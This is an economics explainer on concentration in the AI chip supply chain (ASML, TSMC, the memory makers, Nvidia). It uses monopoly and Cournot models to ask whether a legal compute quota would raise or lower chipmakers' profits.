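# Chip producers' incentives to restrict supply, and how compute quotas would affect their profits

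## The market for AI chips and the argument about quotas

A compute quota is a legal limit on how many AI chips, or how much computing power, companies may produce or sell in a given period. AI governance researchers have discussed quotas as a way to slow AI development, since training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips. Much depends on whether the companies that make those chips would welcome or resist a legal limit on their own output.

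A quota would reduce the number of chips that chipmakers sell, but it would also raise the price of each one. A seller with few rivals can sometimes earn more from a small quantity at a high price than from a large quantity at a low one, so chipmakers might not resist a quota. They would lobby against it if they stood to lose money. If they stood to gain, a government that wanted a quota would have the support of some very rich companies, but would have to watch that they did not shape the limit to suit themselves.

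Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the simplest form of compute quota, a cap on the AI compute that the industry may produce each year. The cap would limit the computing power available for AI and slow its growth, which might give safety research time to catch up. They list it among several options and disagree among themselves about which, if any, are desirable. They also expect that a quota that cut chipmakers' profits would meet persistent opposition from powerful firms. In a footnote, they explain why they think profits would fall, and their reasons depend on how few companies make AI chips and how much power over prices those companies already have.

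### Who makes an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, chips originally developed to render images) are the best-known example. No single company makes an accelerator from start to finish.

The AI supply chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) measured concentration at each stage of the chain and put ASML's share at 100 per cent.

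ASML's customers include the foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs. The largest is TSMC of Taiwan, whose share of the foundry market reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came next with 5.9 per cent, followed by SMIC of China with 5.4 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover contract chipmaking in general, including older and simpler chips for televisions and laptops. For the most advanced logic chips, Akimitsu gives only a figure by country, with 92 per cent of production in Taiwan.

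An accelerator also needs memory. DRAM is ordinary working memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM that sits beside the accelerator and feeds it data quickly. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the markets for both. The research firm TrendForce put Samsung's share of DRAM revenue at 37.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix's at 28.7 per cent and Micron's at 20.6 per cent (as reported in 박, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 2026). Counterpoint, another research firm, gives similar shares and puts the Chinese maker CXMT at about 9 per cent (as reported in 凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026). The three leaders held the entire HBM market in 2025, and Akimitsu puts the largest of them at about 57 per cent. Counterpoint expects Samsung to take the lead in HBM in 2027.

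Packaging then joins the logic chip and memory into one working unit. TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that accelerators need, so it dominates two stages of the supply chain.

The leading firm in chip design is Nvidia, which pays TSMC to manufacture its accelerators and sells the finished product. Akimitsu puts Nvidia's share of accelerators at about 86 per cent, though this is an analyst estimate and less certain than the other figures. Cloud companies, at the end of the chain, buy accelerators in bulk and rent out computing power. The top three (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) held 63 per cent of the cloud market in 2025, which makes it the least concentrated stage described here.

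"Chipmaker" can mean a designer, a foundry or a memory company, and these firms buy from and sell to one another. A quota on finished accelerators would affect all of them, though not necessarily equally.

### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities usually summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Take each firm's share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. A market with one seller scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with a great many tiny sellers scores close to zero. For DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, TrendForce's three largest shares give

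37.8² + 28.7² + 20.6² = 1,428.8 + 823.7 + 424.4 ≈ 2,677.

The remaining 12.9 per cent of the market adds almost nothing to the index if many small firms share it, and 166 if one firm has it all, so the index is between 2,677 and 2,843. United States agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, here a little under four.

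Akimitsu gives the other stages scores of 1,410 for cloud (below the American threshold), 4,174 for HBM, 8,100 for advanced packaging and 10,000 for extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

A high score on the index does not show that firms have market power, which is the ability to keep the price above marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) without losing most customers. The index leaves out prices, costs, how easily buyers could switch, how quickly a new firm could enter, and whether the existing firms undercut each other. Two markets with identical shares can therefore behave very differently, and so can one market in two different years. Micron's operating margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of its products and its running expenses, rose from 32.3 per cent in the summer quarter of 2025 to 80.7 per cent a year later, according to *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*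 (박, 2026). The same three companies led the memory market throughout, but demand from AI data centres rose.

Akimitsu acknowledges that economists have warned against inferring market power directly from concentration. A firm can win a large share because it is more efficient, and a concentration score depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market. Akimitsu replies that each stage of the AI chain is a narrow step with few or no substitutes, so a high score there indicates a real bottleneck. This answers the concern about market definition fairly well, but it doesn't establish what the firm at the bottleneck charges or whether it restricts output.

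### What the margins show

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods sold, shows how prices compare with costs. TSMC's was 66.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). NVIDIA reported 74.9 per cent for the quarter to late October, and Micron's was higher. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) gives an operating margin of 80 per cent for SK hynix. The company's gross margin must be higher, because operating margin also subtracts research, sales and administration.

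| Company | Quarter ending | Gross margin | Operating margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | October 2026 | 74.9% | 66.9% | NVIDIA |
| TSMC | September 2026 | 66.4% | 58.7% | 박 |
| Micron | August 2026 | 87.0% | 80.7% | 박 |
| SK hynix | September 2026 | above 80% | 80% | Nam |

The gross margins for Nvidia and Micron are the companies' adjusted figures; under standard US accounting rules, Nvidia's was 74.8 per cent. Nvidia's operating margin is its operating income of $77.5 billion divided by its revenue of $115.8 billion. Samsung is left out because its group accounts combine memory with phones and televisions.

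The memory makers top the table, which is a little surprising because they have more rivals than Nvidia or TSMC and have sold something close to a commodity for most of their history.

Gross margin excludes the cost of developing the next chip. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include that research, came to $9.2 billion in the quarter. Gross margin also reflects the cost of a new plant only gradually, through depreciation over several years, so a company can report a high gross margin while spending heavily on construction. TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／毛利率稀釋 黃仁昭說明*.

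Gross margin is also an unreliable measure of market power because it compares price with the average cost of the units sold, whereas market power depends on how price compares with the cost of making one more unit. Average cost overstates the cost of one more wafer in a half-empty factory, where it requires little beyond materials and electricity, and badly understates it in a full factory, where it may require a new building. Margins also change for reasons unrelated to pricing power. TSMC's gross margin slipped from the previous quarter because the company shipped more chips from its new 2-nanometre process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

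The table is good evidence that prices are far above average production cost in late 2026. It doesn't show whether producers caused this by restricting supply or whether demand exceeded what existing factories could make.

### Three meanings of "restricting supply"

People who accuse chipmakers of restricting supply may have quite different conduct in mind.

A producer can keep chips off the market by running its factories below capacity, either leaving machines idle or slowing them down. It can do this within weeks and reverse it almost as fast. The leading producers do not appear to be doing it now. TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines, which make the processors for AI servers, ran at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). SK hynix plans to bring its M15X plant in Cheongju up to full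 capacity by the end of the year, according to 박's *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* (2026).

Producers can restrict supply by building too few factories, even if every existing line runs at full capacity. This is much harder to detect than idle lines, because "too few" only means something against a benchmark, such as the number of factories a more competitive industry would have built. According to Counterpoint, the volume of DRAM shipped grew by only about 4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while revenue reached nearly five times its level of a year earlier. Counterpoint expects most of the major new plants to start production only in 2028. Deliberate underbuilding would produce this pattern, but so would an unforeseen jump in demand, because plants take years to build. SK hynix favours the second explanation, as it would have reason to do in either case. It expects the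 shortage to last through 2030, blames technical difficulty and construction time, and says it will invest considerably more in 2027.

Sastry and colleagues expect that an artificial limit on supply, such as a quota, would also discourage investment in new capacity. A new plant takes years and many billions of dollars to build, so lifting the quota later might not produce extra chips for some time.

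**Steering output to some buyers.** A producer can leave some buyers short without cutting total output, by moving capacity to other products or customers. Older types of DRAM became scarce in 2026 because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron shifted production to more advanced lines. Smaller Taiwanese makers filled part of the gap, and one of them, Nanya, increased its DRAM revenue by 59.9 per cent in a single quarter. Micron's client business may be a related case. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that it was the company's only unit to ship less memory in the quarter. That could reflect a choice to serve data centres first, but PC and phone makers were also struggling to absorb further price rises, so weaker demand may explain part of the fall. Long contracts can also steer output. SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 major customers that cover more than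 half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, which leaves less for other buyers.

A quota limits the total supply of chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that a quota alone would not help a government choose who gets them, except that higher prices might shut some buyers out.

### The argument that chipmakers would oppose a quota

The footnote in Sastry and colleagues packs its case into a few sentences. Laid out as steps, it runs as follows.

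1. Under certain assumptions, some limits on supply raise producers' profits. Producers often favour laws that restrict output for this reason.
2. The limit that a regulator would choose in order to slow AI need not be one of these. Nothing guarantees that the two coincide.
3. AI chipmaking is already a concentrated market, which suggests that producers already have substantial power over prices.
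4. A further limit, imposed by regulation, would therefore probably lower their profits, and producers would oppose it.

Suppose, for example, that the price of a chip is P = 120 − Q, where Q is the number of chips on the market, so each additional chip lowers the price by 1. Suppose also that each chip costs 20 to make and that there are no other costs.

If competition among many chipmakers had pushed the price down to their cost of 20 per chip, they would sell 100 chips in total and make no profit. A law that limited output to 80 chips would raise the price to 40. The chipmakers would then make a profit of 20 on each chip, or 1,600 in total, so they should welcome the law.

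Now suppose the regulator worries about AI risk and sets the limit at 10 chips. The price rises to 110 and the chipmakers earn 90 on each chip, or 900 in total. They still do better than under fierce competition, but much worse than under the looser limit. Step 2 of the argument is that a regulator who sets a limit for safety has no reason to choose the one that suits producers.

Step 3 changes the starting point, because with only a few sellers, output may never have been as high as 100. Suppose they already limit output to 80 and earn 1,600 without a legal quota. A cap of 10 would then reduce their profit by 700, and they would presumably lobby against it.

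According to the footnote, a quota could in theory raise profits and win producers' support, but "in practice this seems unlikely". The argument depends mostly on the inference from step 3 to step 4, which is that companies with power over prices have already cut output about as far as is profitable, so any further cut would lower their profits. For this to hold, producers must already be at or close to their most profitable output, which a concentrated market alone doesn't guarantee.

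## One dominant seller: how much it makes and what a cap costs it

A company with no competitors sets the market's total output, so it can choose the quantity that earns it the most profit. Any binding cap, meaning one below that quantity, lowers its profit. The argument that chipmakers would oppose a quota is therefore strongest for a single seller, and Nvidia comes closest to being one, with about 86 per cent of accelerator sales. But a single seller loses very little profit if the cap cuts output only slightly, and a great deal if the cut is deep.

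### Why a single seller stops at 50 chips

In the same market as before (P = 120 − Q, with a cost of 20 per chip), competing chipmakers would sell 100 chips and make no profit. A single seller's profit is what it earns on each chip multiplied by the number of chips:

profit = (P − 20) × Q = (100 − Q) × Q.

This is largest at Q = 50. The price is then 70, and the seller earns 50 on each chip, or 2,500 in total.

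To see why the seller stops there, suppose it has been selling 20 chips at 100 each and wants to sell one more. Every buyer pays the same price, so it has to lower the price to 99 for all of them. The new buyer pays 99, but the other 20 each pay 1 less, so revenue rises by only 79. That 79 is the marginal revenue of the 21st chip, the change in total revenue from selling it. The chip costs 20 to make, so it is still worth selling.

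Marginal revenue falls twice as fast as the price, because each further price cut applies to more chips. Selling a 50th chip brings in 70 but lowers the price of the other 49 by 1 each, so it adds 21 to revenue. A chip costs 20 to make, so profit rises by 1. Selling a 51st brings in 69 but lowers the price of the other 50 by 1 each, so it adds only 19 to revenue, which is less than the chip costs. The seller therefore doesn't make the 51st chip, even though a buyer would pay 69 for it. A small firm among many competitors would make it, because its rivals would bear almost all of the revenue lost to the lower price.

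| Chips sold | Price | Marginal revenue of the last chip | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 101 | 900 |
| 25 | 95 | 71 | 1,875 |
| 40 | 80 | 41 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 70 | 21 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 40 | −39 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 20 | −79 | 0 |

### What a cap takes away

A single seller makes only 50 chips, so a cap of 80 doesn't affect it, though the same cap would give competing chipmakers a profit of 1,600. A cap of 40 raises the price to 80 and cuts the single seller's profit by 4 per cent, to 2,400. A cap of 25 raises the price to 95 and cuts its profit by 25 per cent, to 1,875.

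These losses follow a simple rule. If a cap cuts output by a fraction x, the seller makes 50(1 − x) chips and earns 50(1 + x) on each, so

profit = 50(1 + x) × 50(1 − x) = 2,500 × (1 − x²).

If a cap cuts the seller's output by a fraction x, its profit falls by a fraction x². Cutting output by a tenth costs it 1 per cent of its profit, and cutting output by four-fifths costs it 64 per cent. This rule holds whenever demand is a straight line and every chip costs the same to make, so it doesn't depend on the numbers 120 and 20.

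A mild cap costs the seller little because the last few chips before the 50th add little to profit, while the 26th adds 49. Sastry and colleagues are right that a further limit would lower profits for a seller that has already restricted output to maximize them, but the seller wouldn't necessarily fight every limit equally hard.

Fixed costs make the percentage loss somewhat larger. Nvidia earned a gross profit of about $86.7 billion in the quarter to October 2026 and spent $9.2 billion of it on research and other operating expenses. If a cap cut gross profit by 25 per cent and those expenses didn't change, operating income would fall by 28 per cent.

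### Estimating demand from Nvidia's margin

How far a price rise would reduce Nvidia's sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Call it ε. A seller that wants to sell 1 per cent more has to cut its price by about 1/ε per cent, so each extra chip brings in the price P, less P/ε lost on the other chips. At the most profitable output, this marginal revenue equals marginal cost (MC):

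P − P/ε = MC, or (P − MC)/P = 1/ε.

Under the Lerner rule, the seller's margin as a share of the price equals one divided by the elasticity of demand. In the example, the margin is 50/70, or 71 per cent, and the elasticity is 1.4.

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter to October 2026, which gives only a rough guide to the elasticity of demand for its chips. If that were its true margin on one more chip, and if it were free to choose its most profitable output, the elasticity would be 1/0.748, or about 1.3. A price rise of 1 per cent would then reduce the number of chips it sold by about 1.3 per cent.

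An extra accelerator may cost more to make than the average one when memory is scarce. If it cost 35 per cent of the price rather than 25 per cent, the elasticity of demand would be about 1.5. The Lerner rule rightly excludes research costs, since making one more chip requires no more research. But Nvidia still has to recover those costs, so part of its margin isn't pure gain from market power. Using its operating margin of 66.9 per cent would also give an elasticity of about 1.5.

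A shortage of parts could cause a larger error. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief Colette Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70 per cent for the year to January 2028 and called this "a supply-constrained outlook". If the single seller in the example can get parts for only 40 chips, it charges 80 and has a margin of 75 per cent, almost exactly Nvidia's. The Lerner rule would suggest an elasticity of 1.3, but the true figure at that price is 2. The rule is wrong here because it assumes the seller has chosen its most profitable output, whereas this seller would make more chips if it could.

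The short-run elasticity could instead be below 1.3 if Nvidia is holding prices down to protect its future sales. High prices today encourage customers to design their own chips or adapt their software to a rival's, so a patient seller may charge less than customers would currently pay. There are signs that Nvidia does this. According to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an account of the company's November call, some customers are renewing long-term rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and rental prices for the newer B300 have risen by more than 60 per cent since its launch. Nvidia charges all customers the same price and gives priority to those that have their data centres and funding ready.

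A direct estimate of how buyers respond to price would be better, but Nvidia's published figures don't provide one. Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that the company gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for its new Vera Rubin systems. Rental prices rose while cloud companies were using every Nvidia chip they had, but this shows only that demand grew. Measuring buyers' response would require a price change not caused by demand, such as one caused by a factory accident.

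### How much the shape of demand matters

The x² rule assumes that demand is a straight line. In the example, nobody would pay more than 120 for a chip, so a seller can't make up for a very low cap by charging a very high price. But some buyers of AI chips might pay far more than they do now if supply collapsed.

Suppose instead that the elasticity stays at 1.34 whatever the price. Revenue is then proportional to output raised to the power 0.252 (1 − 1/1.34, calculated before rounding the elasticity). If revenue at the seller's preferred output is 1, cost is 0.252 and profit is 0.748. If a cap halves output, revenue falls only to 0.84, because the price rises by 68 per cent. Cost falls to 0.126, which leaves a profit of 0.714, less than 5 per cent below the uncapped level.

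| Cut in output | Profit lost if demand is a straight line | Profit lost if elasticity stays at 1.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 64% | 17.6% |

The true figures for AI chips probably lie between the two columns. Constant elasticity means buyers never give up or switch to something else, however high the price goes, which is hard to believe. But the table suggests that even a severe cap might cost a dominant seller much less than the straight-line example implies.

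A parts shortage, by contrast, makes a mild cap cost the seller more. A seller that freely chose to make 50 chips loses only 1 in profit if a cap cuts its output to 49. A seller that wanted to make 50 but could get parts for only 40 loses 21 if a cap cuts its output to 39. If that seller also keeps its price at 70 when buyers would pay 80, it loses 50 on each chip cut, and a 10 per cent cut in output reduces its profit by 10 per cent unless it raises the price. As long as Nvidia is short of parts, it would have good reason to resist even a small cut.

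### Nvidia's growth and its steady margin

Nvidia's accounts contain evidence both for and against the idea that it is holding output down. The table below shows its revenue, gross margin and supply commitments (the components and manufacturing capacity it has agreed to buy). Fortune (2026) gives the commitments for the first two quarters, and Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives those for the next two. The latest figure comes from 东方财富网.

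| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin | Supply commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0bn | 73.4% | $50.3bn |
| January 2026 | $68.1bn | 75.0% | $95.2bn |
| April 2026 | $81.6bn | 74.9% | $119bn |
| July 2026 | $96.2bn | 75.0% | $279bn |
| October 2026 | $115.8bn | 74.8% | $390bn |

The last two commitment figures may not be comparable. In July, supply made up $279 billion of a wider total of $366 billion, which also covered items such as cloud services and equity investments. Guarantees and agreements to support customers brought the total to about $530 billion. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion a quarter later. The total would probably have risen by more than about $10 billion if supply commitments alone had grown by $111 billion, so the $390 billion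 may include more than supply. Even so, the July figure was more than five times that of the previous October.

The steady margin is the main sign in these accounts that Nvidia may be limiting supply. Revenue doubled without any lasting fall in the margin, even though memory became much more expensive. Nvidia expected memory costs to push the margin down to between 71 and 72 per cent in the quarter to January 2027, but it expected price rises to bring it back to between 72 and 73 per cent the following year. A company facing close competition would struggle to pass on its costs like this. But a shortage would also support the margin, even if Nvidia had no wish to limit output.

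The growth in revenue doesn't by itself rule out that Nvidia is restricting supply, because higher prices alone can raise revenue. But a rough calculation suggests that most of the increase came from selling more hardware. In August, Nvidia put its potential revenue per gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $25 billion for its Blackwell generation and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026, about $20 billion came from Vera Rubin. If the rest came from Blackwell, Nvidia sold enough hardware for about 4 gigawatts. A year earlier, Nvidia (2025) reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion, enough for about 2 gigawatts at the Blackwell rate. Computing power would have grown faster than gigawatts, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

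Nvidia is also paying other firms to expand, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted fewer accelerators on the market. Its agreements with Amkor, a packaging company, are worth nearly $3 billion and include advance payments for expansion in Arizona and South Korea, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, which reprints a company press release. Kinsus of Taiwan plans a more than 3.5-fold expansion of the capacity it reserves for Nvidia in substrates, the bases on which chips sit. In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the year to January 2028 from 70 to 75 per cent (Wheatley 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

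Nvidia could have a reason to stop rivals from getting production capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchases effectively deny competitors enough capacity at TSMC and elsewhere. The same orders could increase Nvidia's output and reduce everyone else's, and we can't tell which effect is larger from the size of the commitments alone.

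A seller can increase its output and still make less than a competitive industry would. Suppose the number of buyers in the example doubles, so that twice as many chips sell at every price. Competing chipmakers would now make 200 chips. A single seller would still make only half as many, 100, at the same price of 70 and the same margin of 71 per cent. Its output and revenue would have doubled while its margin stayed the same, a pattern similar to Nvidia's over the past year.

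A fixed cap costs the seller more as demand grows. A cap of 50 costs the single seller nothing before demand doubles. Afterwards it cuts output to half of what the seller would choose, and profit is 3,750 instead of 5,000. The seller still earns more than it did before demand doubled, but it would lobby to recover the lost 1,250. If Nvidia's preferred output grew by 75 per cent in a year, in line with its revenue forecast, a freeze at the old level would hold output 43 per cent below what Nvidia would choose. Under the x² rule, that would cost it about 18 per cent of its uncapped profit.

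### Financing customers instead of cutting prices

Nvidia also helps customers pay for its chips. Many of these customers are neoclouds, young cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips and can't borrow as cheaply as Amazon or Microsoft. Under one arrangement, Nvidia reassures lenders by guaranteeing a minimum income on part of a neocloud's data centre, and in return takes a share of the rental income above that minimum. It has also invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. Its largest guarantee, of up to $105 billion, supports a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease.

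Critics call this circular financing because money Nvidia invests in its customers can come back as chip sales. Nvidia replies that AI developers have more demand than they can serve, and that other customers could use the chips if one developer failed.

Dina (2026), *‘I don’t even need you guys’*, summarises the later of two Wall Street Journal reports on these deals, both published in November 2026. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told his finance team that the big cloud companies planned to use other chips. Their plans left Nvidia committed to buying more wafers and memory than it needed. By the end of August, Nvidia had scaled back its support for the Ohio campus and paused some other deals. In October, Huang told neocloud executives that they were charging their customers too little.

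The other report was a profile of Kress. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia deliberately kept GPU prices high through circular financing deals, report claims*, it described how Nvidia pushed for more financing deals to keep prices high while it had too many wafers on order from TSMC. It also quoted a story that Huang told major clients about a soup seller with too many customers and not enough soup. TechSpot takes the story as a hint that Nvidia's financing inflated prices by making demand look stronger than it was, which is a fairly weak inference.

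The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, goes further than the article, which says only that the Journal's reporting "led to speculation" about artificial scarcity. The article also reports the critic Ed Zitron's claim that roughly half of the chips Nvidia has sold, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, are sitting in warehouses. Nvidia's inventory was $31.6 billion in July, so most of those chips would have to be with customers. That would mean Nvidia had sold more than its customers could install, which is the opposite of restricting supply.

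None of these accounts reports that Nvidia refused to sell chips it had or told suppliers to make fewer. They also differ on the order of events. Tangermann describes a surplus that led Huang to seek more financing deals, while Dina describes a surplus alongside a retreat from such deals. That same August, Kress told investors that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Nvidia may have had too much on order for later years and too little for immediate delivery, but the published accounts don't show whether it did.

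The reported strategy makes sense for a seller with market power. Suppose the single seller in the example has already paid for parts for 60 chips, 10 more than it would like. It could sell them all by cutting its price from 70 to 60, which would raise revenue from 3,500 to 3,600. Or it could keep the price at 70 and subsidise only the 10 extra buyers, who are willing to pay between 60 and 69. If it gives each of them just enough to reach 70, the subsidies cost 55 in total and the seller keeps 4,145. Nvidia's guarantees similarly favour selected customers while the official price stays the same for everyone, but a guarantee costs Nvidia money only if it has to honour it.

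Either way, the seller sells 60 chips instead of 50. Nvidia's financing of customers added buyers, which may well have kept its prices higher than they would otherwise have been. The financing is decent evidence that Nvidia has power over prices, but it does little to show that Nvidia withheld chips.

### Rival accelerators and customers' own chips

Nvidia's power over prices is limited because its largest customers can use other chips. AMD sells competing accelerators, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have designed their own. The plans Huang described to his finance team suggest that the threat is real, but it had not yet reduced Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's revenue from the largest cloud companies rose 23 per cent to $60 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to 东方财富网. Amazon's cloud business had agreed in August to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs. Smaller clouds, ordinary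 companies and governments make up nearly half of Nvidia's data-centre business, and few of them could design their own chips.

Suppose that buyers in the example can get an equally good chip elsewhere for 50. The dominant seller can no longer charge 70, so it charges 50 (or a fraction less), sells 70 chips and earns 2,100. If a cap limited this seller alone to 40 chips, the buyers it could not supply would turn to the alternative, the price would stay at 50, and the seller's profit would fall to 1,200. Its profit and output would both fall by 43 per cent, because it could no longer make up for lost sales with a higher price.

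A cap on the whole industry could instead raise the dominant seller's profit. If all chipmakers together could sell only 40 chips, buyers could not get more from other suppliers, and the price would rise to 80. A dominant seller that kept the right to make all 40 would earn 2,400, which is 300 more than without a cap.

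## A few rival sellers: why a cap can raise their profits

Three competing chipmakers produce more chips than would maximize their combined profit. A legal cap can reduce their output to a more profitable level, which none of them could do alone. Whether it raises profits depends on how many sellers there are, how they compete and how much the cap reduces output.

### Cournot competition

In 1838 Augustin Cournot described a market in which each seller decides how much to make, taking its rivals' output as given. The price then settles at the level where buyers take everything made. Economists use this model, known as Cournot competition, for industries with a few sellers.

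In the market used so far (P = 120 − Q, with a cost of 20 per chip), three identical Cournot sellers would each make 25 chips, for a total output of 75 and a price of 45. Each would earn 625, for a combined profit of 1,875. At the joint-profit maximum, the output that gives the sellers the highest combined profit, they would make 50 chips in total and earn 2,500.

They overshoot because each firm has no reason to count the losses its extra chips cause its rivals. Suppose a firm has made 24 chips and its two rivals have made 25 each, so the price is 46. A 25th chip would sell for 45 and lower the price of the firm's other 24 chips by 1 each, adding 21 to its revenue and 20 to its costs. The firm makes the chip because its own profit rises by 1, even though the lower price reduces its rivals' profits by 50 and the three firms' combined profit falls by 49.

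A firm that cut back alone would lose profit and help its rivals. If it cut its output to a third of 50, or about 17 chips, its profit would fall from 625 to 556 and each rival's would rise to 833. If all three agreed to make 17 each and kept to it, each would earn 833, but any one of them could earn 1,111 by breaking the agreement and making 33. Competition law usually forbids such agreements, though several memory makers made them around 2000. Under a legal cap, the government enforces the limit.

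### How deep a cap can go

Let the government cap total output at K chips and give each firm an equal share. As long as K is below 75, every firm would like to make more than its share, so total output is exactly K and

total profit = (100 − K) × K.

Total profit peaks at a cap of 50 and falls equally on both sides. Caps of 40 and 60 both give 2,400, and caps of 25 and 75 both give 1,875. The three firms together produce 75 without a cap, so any cap between 25 and 75 raises their total profit. A cap of 50 raises it the most, by a third.

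With n equal sellers, each makes 100/(n + 1) chips, and total output is 100n/(n + 1). The point at the same height on the other side of the peak is

100 − 100n/(n + 1) = 100/(n + 1),

which is 1/n of the original output. A cap therefore raises total profit as long as it leaves more than 1/n of what the firms made before. The result holds for any straight-line demand and any constant cost per chip. Put another way, the whole industry could shrink to the size of one of its members before its profit fell below the starting level.

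| Equal sellers | Output without a cap | Price | Total profit | A cap raises profit if it leaves more than | Gain from the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 2,500 | no such cap | none |
| 2 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 2,222 | 33.3 chips (50%) | 12.5% |
| 3 | 75 | 45 | 1,875 | 25 chips (33%) | 33% |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 1,600 | 20 chips (25%) | 56% |
| 10 | 90.9 | 29.1 | 826 | 9.1 chips (10%) | 203% |

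### What "concentrated" leaves open

A market with three equal sellers has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,333, which counts as highly concentrated, as does a market with a single seller. Yet a cap of 40 lowers the single seller's profit by 4 per cent and raises the three sellers' combined profit by 28 per cent. Sastry and colleagues infer from concentration that a quota would probably reduce chipmakers' profits. That is right if the sellers already act as one, but if they compete, a moderate cap raises their profits. A cap of 10 would reduce profits in either case, so the conclusion is safer for severe quotas than for mild ones.

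High margins don't settle the matter. A Cournot seller with a share s of the market bears only that share of the revenue lost when the price falls, so the Lerner rule becomes

(P − MC)/P = s/ε,

where ε is the elasticity of demand for the whole market. A margin of 74.8 per cent, like Nvidia's, would fit a single seller facing an elasticity of 1.3. It would equally fit three equal sellers facing an elasticity of about 0.45. In that market a 1 per cent price rise across the industry would reduce sales by only 0.45 per cent, so a small cap would raise revenue while cutting costs. To predict who would support a quota, a government would need to know how buyers respond when all accelerators become dearer.

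### Sellers of different sizes

Real chipmakers are not identical. Give the three firms costs of 10, 20 and 30 per chip, and they make 35, 25 and 15 chips. The total is still 75 and the price is still 45. Now cap output at 50 and divide it in proportion to past production. The price rises to 70 and all three gain, but very unequally:

| Cost per chip | Profit without a cap | Profit with a cap of 50 | Gain |
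|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,225 | 1,400 | 14% |
| 20 | 625 | 833 | 33% |
| 30 | 225 | 400 | 78% |

The 1/n result generalises to firms with different costs. With straight-line demand and a cap divided by past production, a firm gains as long as the cap, as a fraction of the industry's original output, is larger than the firm's market share. A firm with cost c and share s makes sK chips under the cap and earns 120 − K − c on each. Its profit is the same at K = 75, the industry's original output, as at K = 45 − c, the number of chips the firm made before the cap, and is higher in between. The largest firm therefore gains only if the cap stays above 35, while the smallest gains from any cap above 15.

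The market shares reported earlier for accelerators and DRAM give a rough idea of which sellers might want which caps. The table treats accelerators and DRAM as separate Cournot markets, each with linear demand, a constant cost per chip and enough factory capacity to make as many chips as the sellers choose.

| Seller | Market share | Gains if the cap cuts output by less than | Effect on profit of halving output |
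|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (accelerators) | 86% | 14% | −21% |
| Samsung (DRAM) | 37.8% | 62% | +16% |
| SK hynix (DRAM) | 28.7% | 71% | +37% |
| Micron (DRAM) | 20.6% | 79% | +71% |

Even the best cap would raise Nvidia's profit by less than 1 per cent, so for practical purposes Nvidia can be treated as a single seller. A cap could raise the memory makers' profits by more, at least when they have spare factory capacity.

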